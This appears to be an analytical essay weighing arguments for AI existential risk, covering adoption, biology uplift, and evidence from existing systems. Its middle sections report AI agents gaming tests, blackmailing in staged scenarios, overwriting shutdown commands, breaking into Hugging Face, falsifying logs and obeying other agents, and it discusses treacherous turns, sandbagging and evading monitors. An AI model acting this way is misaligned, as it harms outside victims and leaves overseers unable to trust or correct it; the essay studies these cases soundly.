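In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that even broad abilities would change the world slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant, but they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. Test scores measure progress in methods. Adoption takes much longer, and in safety-critical work they expect it to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

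Economic evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies, which build their own tools and need nobody's approval to use them for coding. The limits they describe are therefore weakest in the one industry where the feedback argument depends on speed.

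Their other argument concerns power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are vastly more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors, whose brains were much the same, because they have better tools and institutions. If power comes from tools, a machine does not become powerful just by becoming clever, and people who use AI become more powerful too. This is a good objection to treating superintelligence as magic. But many of the tools that make people powerful now run on computers, so a machine could use them without building them first.

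*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. The cure scenario raises a further difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow adoption protects people only if it keeps the machine away from the systems it would need to harm them. Hospitals may take twenty years to trust a machine with their patients, but a machine trying to harm those patients would not wait for the hospitals to adopt it.

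### What holds back a cure for cancer

In Russell's cancer story, the machine reads the whole biomedical literature within hours. Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor, thinks this would help less than people imagine. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In his view, no amount of thought about the existing literature would reveal how the human body works, because many of the necessary facts are not in it. Somebody has to find them by experiment, which takes time because cells grow at their own pace.

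*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle to curing cancer. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, which companies use as a selling point, but she is not sceptical about the dangers of AI.

One obstacle to a cure is that "cancer" covers many diseases, which differ from patient to patient and even between parts of the same tumour. Tumours also evolve in response to the body around them. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says that each advance in the science has revealed more complexity, so a single cure may not exist.

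The second is a lack of rules and data. AI does best in fields like chess, which has complete rules, a clear way to win and immediate feedback. Biology has no complete set of rules. AI already helps where good data exist. It can find breast cancer in scans, for example, because radiologists have labelled a great many of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded at one well-defined problem. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, it could learn from shapes that biologists had already worked out, and scientists had ways to check its predictions. No comparable "Cancer Data Bank" exists, and researchers could collect much of the data only as fast as people age.

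Time is another obstacle, because it takes five years to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years. Javorsky compares the problem to trying to speed up a pregnancy by adding engineers. A simulation might avoid the wait, but she says that even covering the Earth in computer chips would not be enough to simulate a minute of one person's biology. That seems too pessimistic as an objection to simulation in general, since a useful model need not include every molecule. The model would still have to be accurate about what it did include, and checking that takes experiments.

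Her last main obstacle is money. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who agrees with much of her essay, picks out two of her examples, neither of which a cleverer scientist could have solved in the laboratory. New antibiotics make little profit because doctors have to use them sparingly to prevent resistance. The drug tanespimycin was difficult to produce and its patent was close to expiring, so further investment was hard to justify.

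Javorsky argues that intelligence is not the bottleneck. She says that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed roughly flat. The five-year survival rate for cancer of the oesophagus was 20% when her father developed it in 2011, and 21.9% fourteen years later.

The survival figures are sobering, but they don't quite prove her point. A superintelligence is supposed to improve our ability to make sense of research, which is different from adding more papers. She also says there are already more brilliant scientists than anyone can fund. Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist whose laboratory built a research agent called Biomni, thinks expertise is scarce, however. In *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, he says that very few places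 have enough of it for cutting-edge science, and that AI agents could give everyone else access to it.

Both could be right, because expertise may be plentiful overall but scarce in most hospitals. Even the optimists expect a cure to take time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Javorsky thinks that is far too hopeful, but even Amodei's timeline is much longer than the weeks in Russell's story.

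Russell's machine gives everyone tumours because reading was not enough and it needs experiments. A machine with no regard for people would escape some of Javorsky's obstacles, since it would need neither consent nor profits, but it could not make tumours or patients respond any faster. In Alexander's story, these obstacles make the outcome worse. The machine compares medicine with missiles, so anything that makes medicine slower or less certain favours the missiles.

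### Whether the same obstacles protect people

If intelligence alone cannot find a cure for cancer, perhaps it cannot produce a new weapon either. The clinical trials that delay real medicines would also get in the way of the cancer drug from Alexander's sealed cave. The machine would have to design, without first trying it on people, a drug that passed every trial and did its harm only later. Kelly and Javorsky think no amount of reading can provide the knowledge needed to do that.

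Biology laboratories still cannot carry out everything that AI can compute. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes this gap as a significant constraint.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them basic tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone over eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

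Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The people with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. They also tended to get further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

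These models did very well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that answering questions correctly is different from getting a novice to carry out the answers. It is much weaker evidence that AI gives no dangerous help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them.

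In two other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate steps without combining them into a complete project.

The trial is even weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would not have to depend on beginners. It might hire or deceive experienced staff, or use automated equipment. That would overcome the shortage of skilled workers, but an experienced biologist still has to wait for an experiment to finish and may notice what it is for.

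### Curing is harder than killing

The usual reply is that destruction needs much less knowledge than healing. Plenty of things kill cancer cells, but it is hard to kill them without killing the patient. A cure has to work in different bodies, against tumours that adapt, and leave almost everything else undamaged. Someone who only wants to cause harm can ignore most of those requirements. They can also prepare several attacks and need only one to work, whereas a failed drug trial may set a project back by years.

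A hostile machine might not have to invent anything. In Alexander's story it uses nuclear missiles, which people have already designed, built and tested, so Kelly's argument about the need for experiments has little force here. Modern societies also depend on electricity, food distribution and communications, all of which can fail. The machine would still have to gain access to these systems and keep it after people noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2026 that AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, but taking control of a nuclear arsenal would be far harder.

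The reply is convincing about mass killing but less so about killing everyone. Just as a cancer treatment may fail if it leaves a few tumour cells alive, an attack may not cause extinction if it leaves a few thousand people alive. The survivors would live in different places, get their food in different ways, and react to what was happening. Thorstad cites a growing agreement that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

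Alexander treats it as certain that the missiles would leave nobody alive, so the fifth premise fails for his version. His machine might still launch them. Suppose, as before, that there are 50 million cases of cancer and that developing a medicine removes an expected 25 million. Missiles that killed 60% of people everywhere would remove 30 million cases and still score higher, as long as the machine gave no weight to life. But radiation would give many of the survivors cancer, and the machine would probably lose the electricity and equipment it needed to do anything about those new cases. A machine that could foresee this would have a reason to choose a different plan, or to wait until it had a more reliable way of killing everyone.

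Those who worry about AI can instead argue for a less dramatic scenario, in which some people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of this argument, in which machines gain power through ordinary means such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. This requires no godlike intelligence or new science. Thorstad replies that nobody has yet shown in enough detail how such abilities would let machines permanently defeat humanity, when people have the same abilities and would be using them too.

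The machine would also depend on people for some time, because they run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts. If it killed them before it had robots and factories that could do all of this, it would soon stop working. That would keep the cancer machine from finishing its task only if some people survived, but a machine built to keep making paperclips would need the robots and factories before it killed everyone. Building them would take years of mining, construction and testing, however intelligent the machine was, and people would have that time to notice.

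## What the behaviour of existing systems shows

People's chances of noticing a machine's preparations depend partly on how machines behave before they are strong enough to win. No existing system could kill everyone, so testing them can't settle the fourth and fifth premises, which concern superhuman ability. The tests can show whether ordinary training produces machines that pursue a score at the expense of what people wanted, whether those machines do so knowingly, and whether they conceal it or resist being stopped.

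In the cancer-cure scenario, the machine can tell what people want but does something else because that scores better. A harmful result alone does not show that an existing system behaves this way, since the system may have made a mistake through lack of skill or followed a harmful instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), also separates capability, meaning that a system can do something, from propensity, meaning that it tends to do it unasked. A model that lies only when told to can help people deceive others, but it does not much resemble the machine in the scenario.

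### Cheating on scored tasks

Specification gaming is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade earlier that played a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. This example supports the first premise, because the score left out something the designers wanted, but it has no bearing on the second, because the program had no concept of a race.

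Language models can read the rules, so their cheating is more revealing. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a disallowed method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

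METR did not publish a rate, but said it had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's measured time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
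|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the cheating was more than an occasional oddity. Where the model broke a stated rule, it probably did not do so simply because it didn't know what people wanted. But METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs that no rule mentioned, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

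OpenAI's own documentation, which R&D World quotes, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

As a sceptic can point out, cheating in a programming test is a long way from killing the patients, and nothing in METR's results suggests that the model would give up anything important for a higher score. The results matter because they show where such behaviour comes from. When OpenAI later examined a training run for another model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on and that the training had reinforced it. One agent, told to recreate a software package, raised the question of whether it was allowed to get hold of the original and copy it, and wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the original into its answer and received a high reward.

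### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would act against the companies using them. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger Willison, quotes Anthropic's description of an early version of the test. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

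Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models had only harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. Models from every developer acted maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. *Agentic Misalignment Threat File* (Sluijs, 2026), an independent summary of the research, puts the highest blackmail rate at 96 in 100 runs.

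This appears to support the third premise, that a machine will resist correction, because in some scenarios the model faced replacement and in others the company's plans conflicted with its goal, as in the standard theory of why a machine would resist being switched off. But the people were fictional, and the researchers had written the plot. Summerfield and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a language model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't reveal what he wants or how he will behave after the show.

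The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when applied to an agent, because an actor knows when the play is over, while an agent might treat a real office as a scene and send a real threat. The harm would not depend on whether the agent "really" wanted to survive.

The stronger part of the objection concerns frequency. Suppose companies give agents a billion tasks a year and one in a million resembles Anthropic's story. If agents resorted to blackmail in 96% of those 1,000 tasks, there would be 960 attempts a year. If real offices nearly always offered another way out and the rate fell to 1%, there would be 10. Anthropic measured what models do in the story, but not how often they will get into a similar position or how much the missing alternatives matter.

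Summerfield and colleagues make a similar objection to a shutdown test by Palisade Research. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues say that conflicting instructions might produce the same wavering in a harmless setting, such as when someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. This is a fair account of a model that has to choose between finishing its work and stopping, but it is harder to apply to the runs in which models interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

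### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately and without internet access. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw.

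The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR from about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. Roughly 1,200 agents found a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained access to private records. The attackers were a majority of the agents that had found the message board, but a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

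The agents' apparent goal was to pass the test, though they could already produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had.

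Of the three cases, this is the closest to the second premise, that a machine pursues its goal even if it knows what people meant. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. In an example that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then, "Yet goal solution." As in the cancer story, the harm was a means to a goal that had nothing to do with the victim.

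In other ways, the agents behaved unlike the cancer machine. Some risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to help the others. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". A machine that maximised only its own score would have had no reason to do either. This incident therefore does not refute Grace's doubt about whether advanced AI will consistently maximise anything.

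The evidence on resistance is also mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts. Wherever Wijk and colleagues saw a reason for this, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one of them took the error message for a service problem and decided to wait. But other agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

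This incident makes the sixth premise, that nobody stops the machine in time, look more plausible. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided that the test need not stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, which erased their messages, but new agents started another board within days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. People had noticed the warning signs but had not understood how serious they were. These agents were far from superintelligent, and Hugging Face did eventually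 shut them out.

### How well the evidence stands up

Summerfield and colleagues published their criticism a year before the intrusion. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

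Some sceptics think research on AI scheming has several weaknesses. They say that much of it relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions, and that researchers seldom define in advance what would count as scheming and describe models in terms of human motives without enough justification. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and got him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

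Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and they accept some of the evidence. They agree, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated in an experiment where it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. But they object that the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might be bad chess.

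Several of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face case. Nobody invented a story in which attacking another company was the only way to succeed, and the victim was real. The instructions prohibited the agents' methods, so the agents weren't simply obeying the people running the test. The case also doesn't depend on one memorable quotation, since Wijk and colleagues counted hundreds of agents taking part.

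The agents' motives remain uncertain, because the finding about the scorer comes from their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such text may only partly reflect how a model reached its decision. Wijk and colleagues had so much of this text that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. They say that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have deceived the researchers themselves.

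Agents also obeyed other agents, which gave them assignments once they reached the message board. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent wrote "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate on some tasks and believes the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. An agent that takes orders from the wrong source is dangerous, but in a different way from one that pursues its own goal.

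The other main objection is that OpenAI made mistakes in setting up the test. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* blames the combination of models with fewer restrictions on hacking and an isolated environment that failed to contain them. OpenAI's results partly support this. When it later tested how readily a model would break into outside systems, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold if the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. OpenAI also says that the monitors it used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if they had been running.

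Those mistakes explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (giving models the goals it intended) as of security. The cure scenario also begins with a mistake by the people in charge, so the sceptic can't dismiss the incident just by pointing to human error.

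The sceptic can say that people learn from mistakes. Pinker's argument from the safety record of advanced societies requires smaller failures to come first, and the Hugging Face attack was one. OpenAI responded by tightening its safeguards and pausing some training. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators agrees that the attack was a major warning shot, but fears that it "might be the last one we get".

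### The treacherous turn and the problem of evil

The next machine might give no further warning if it hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them successfully. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. He raises it against proposals to test a machine in a sealed environment and release it only after it has behaved well for long enough, because a hostile machine that understood the test would also behave well.

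The legal scholar Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this to an argument about God. Some suffering, such as a fawn's slow, unseen death in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Some philosophers conclude that it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good, all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. "Sceptical theists" reply that people can't draw this inference because God might have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that people can't infer that a machine is good because it seems good. Both arguments rely on a mind so superior that people can infer little about its purposes from appearances.

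Critics say that sceptical theism proves too much. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help. But if apparently pointless suffering may serve some greater good, a sceptical theist has to wonder whether helping would prevent that good.

Danaher thinks the idea of the treacherous turn may have a similar drawback. Bostrom says a machine might hide its abilities as well as its aims, even by deliberately failing tests. If so, a dangerous machine might already exist. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which could be hiding their abilities and waiting to act.

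He sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this conclusion as absurd and give up or revise the idea that led to it. People successfully judge technology by its past behaviour all the time. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody lives as if it might not. On this view, Bostrom has applied the same general doubt to AI, and careful testing remains a good guide.

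The other response is to accept the conclusion. People have little idea what a superintelligence could do, so scenarios that seem outlandish may not be. In that case, Bostrom isn't worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine is already waiting to act. A machine's apparent benefits would not justify continuing, because they might be part of a longer plan.

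Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, though he notes one difference that favours the second. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence of God's purposes, whereas a machine's behaviour in a sealed test is a much narrower sample. He thinks the dispute depends on how plausible a possibility must be before people should act on it.

A position between the two responses is possible, because good behaviour is evidence of safety unless a hostile machine is at least as likely to show it as a safe one. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a safe machine would always pass their test. A pass is then stronger evidence of safety the less likely a hostile machine is to pass.

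| Chance that a hostile machine passes | Chance that the machine is hostile, after it passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

Bostrom's argument describes the top row. Danaher's examples belong much further down the table, since nobody had any reason to think that Watson could fake its way through a test. Repeated tests also reduce suspicion. If a hostile machine had a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results were independent, ten passes would lower the probability that the machine was hostile from 10% to 3.7%. But a hostile machine that had learned to recognise tests might pass all ten for that reason, and the later passes would add little evidence of safety.

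People can trust tests partly instead of trusting them completely or shutting everything down. But they need some idea of how good a machine is at deception, which is hard to discover from its behaviour alone.

### Looking inside, and testing at each stage

One possible way out is to look inside the machine. Bostrom expected programmers to try this and thought it would fail, because a clever enough machine would suspect surveillance and "adjust its thinking accordingly". That may be true of some future machine, but to evade surveillance it would also have to know which signs people were looking for and be able to plan without producing them.

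The Hugging Face agents did not manage this. They tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which openly discussed the falsification. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious falsifications. They admit that they could have missed better ones, but in that case they would have expected to find some of intermediate quality too.

A model's written reasoning gives only a partial view of what it is doing. In one set of experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written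 reasoning. Researchers can also study the neural network's activity, which doesn't depend on what the model writes, but they have to work out what that activity means.

The other possible way out is to test machines repeatedly as they become more capable. A machine has to be able to deceive before it can deceive well, so its first attempts may be clumsy enough to catch. Bostrom accepts that there could be a period of clumsy attempts but thinks it might be very short, because a machine that saw the need to hide its plans could quickly hide that realisation too. If abilities grow gradually from one model to the next, the period might last months or years. The tampering in July 2026 could be an early example of a clumsy attempt, even though it targeted a scorer.

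This works only if people can tell how capable a machine is. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours because of cheating that METR had detected, and a model that deliberately did badly would be harder to measure. Models can do this in artificial conditions. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be released if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse with this warning than without it.

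Developers also have to interpret improvements correctly. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic may object that good and bad behaviour now both count as signs of danger. That would be fair if nobody could distinguish a model with fewer faults from one that hides them better. Developers can try to tell them apart by training a model to conceal a known fault and checking whether the monitors find it. If they do, a clean result on another model is more believable, at least for faults of that kind. METR says outsiders can't run this kind of check in an ordinary pre-release test because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

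## How likely the whole chain is

Tests and monitors are only one way to catch a dangerous machine. The sixth premise is that nobody stops the machine in time. Some sceptics reply that it would have to get past many obstacles in full view of the people it threatened. How much this reply lowers the overall risk depends on how the six premises are related.

### Checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They identify three ways one species has wiped out another: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Superior intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out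 were likely more intelligent than plants.

Richards and colleagues argue that AI cannot do any of these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve them, much as people have a reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could manage without people only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software. It could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control. Even its effect on the climate depends on data centres, which "do not build themselves". At each of these steps, people could see the danger growing and intervene.

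Dependence on people would restrain a paperclip maximiser more than the cancer machine, and the cancer machine breaks into the nuclear base without waiting for a government to let it in. Richards and colleagues consider a machine that manipulates people into deploying weapons for it. They would treat this like phishing, by training people and writing software to detect the deception. That is sensible, but somebody would have to build those defences, and they might not work against a manipulator far more skilful than phishers.

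*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns the essay and some similar remarks into a formal argument. Pinker, for example, said that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. In 2016, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. The formal argument has five checkpoints, at which people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons, and whether to shut it down.

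Swoboda and colleagues find the last four unconvincing because, in their view, these come after the superintelligence exists. It could make money on the financial markets, impersonate people and break into military networks, so it would not need anyone to give it resources or weapons. It could also copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off.

This list will not persuade a sceptic who doubts the fifth premise, that superhuman capability is enough to kill everyone, because it mostly follows from the definition of superintelligence. Some of the four checkpoints could also come earlier. People could automate the economy and connect AI to weapons while the machines were still fairly weak. Intervening would be easy then, but people would have little reason to do it because the machines were weak.

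Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted, a breakthrough can bring sudden progress, and attempts to interpret a neural network can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

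The formal argument also assumes rather quickly that people who have an opportunity to intervene will use it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had an alert before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue.

In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) says the best sceptical response is that institutions will deal with problems as they arise, as they have with thousands of earlier inventions. He expects this to work well for a while, but it assumes that machines improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who said he spoke as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. As for turning the machines off, Nielsen asks whether society could turn off Facebook if it proved harmful on balance, given how many powerful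 interests now depend on it.

Several checkpoints are also less reassuring if they tend to fail together. Suppose there are four, and an 80% chance that the machine's preparations are visible, in which case each checkpoint has a 60% chance of stopping it. There is a 20% chance that its preparations are hidden or very fast, and then each checkpoint has only a 5% chance. On average, a checkpoint stops the machine 49% of the time. Someone who treated the four as independent would calculate that it gets past all of them with a probability of 0.51⁴, or about 7%. The correct figure is

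0.8 × 0.4⁴ + 0.2 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18.

Nearly all of that 18% comes from the hidden case, so adding more checkpoints that rely on somebody noticing the machine's plan would not help much. Safeguards that work even when nobody notices the plan are more valuable. For example, the machine can't remotely break into a missile's launch system that no network reaches.

### Multiplying the premises

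The cure scenario needs all six premises, so its probability is the product of six numbers. Each number is the probability of a premise *given that the earlier ones are true*:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5).

If the six numbers are equal, the product is as follows.

| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability that all six are true |
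|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Someone can therefore find every step quite likely and still think the whole story is probably false. Small differences in the estimates also change the product a lot. If one person gives each premise 80% and another gives each 90%, they agree about nearly everything, but the second thinks the conclusion is twice as likely as the first does.

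The conditions on each premise are easy to forget. The sixth premise is about whether people would stop a machine that already has a terrible goal, resists correction, is far more capable than they are and can kill everyone. People are less likely to stop that machine than an ordinary dangerous one.

Treating the premises as independent can make the whole chain look much less likely than it is. For example, suppose AI safety is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise taken alone then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first premise turns out to be true, safety is probably hard, so the probability of the second rises to 82%. If the second is also true, the third has a probability of 89%, and the rest have about 90% each as the earlier ones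 prove true. Multiplying the first premise's 50% by these conditional probabilities gives 27%, about 17 times the figure for independent premises.

Ignoring the connection between the premises can also make the scenario look more probable than it is. If machines openly resisted correction while they were still weak, people would take more precautions, and the sixth premise would become less likely.

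### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to such an argument. Its premises differ from those of the cure scenario. They concern AI systems that permanently take power from people, with or without killing them, and they do not assume a machine that maximises a single score or becomes superintelligent overnight. The systems Carlsmith considers can plan, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

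| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
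| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The checkpoints argument affects more than one step of this estimate. Carlsmith doubts that the damage will reach a trillion dollars, in part because he expects smaller accidents to warn people first. Even after damage on that scale, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he thinks the world might still bring the problem under control. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects less responsible developers to put pressure on the others.

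He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it.

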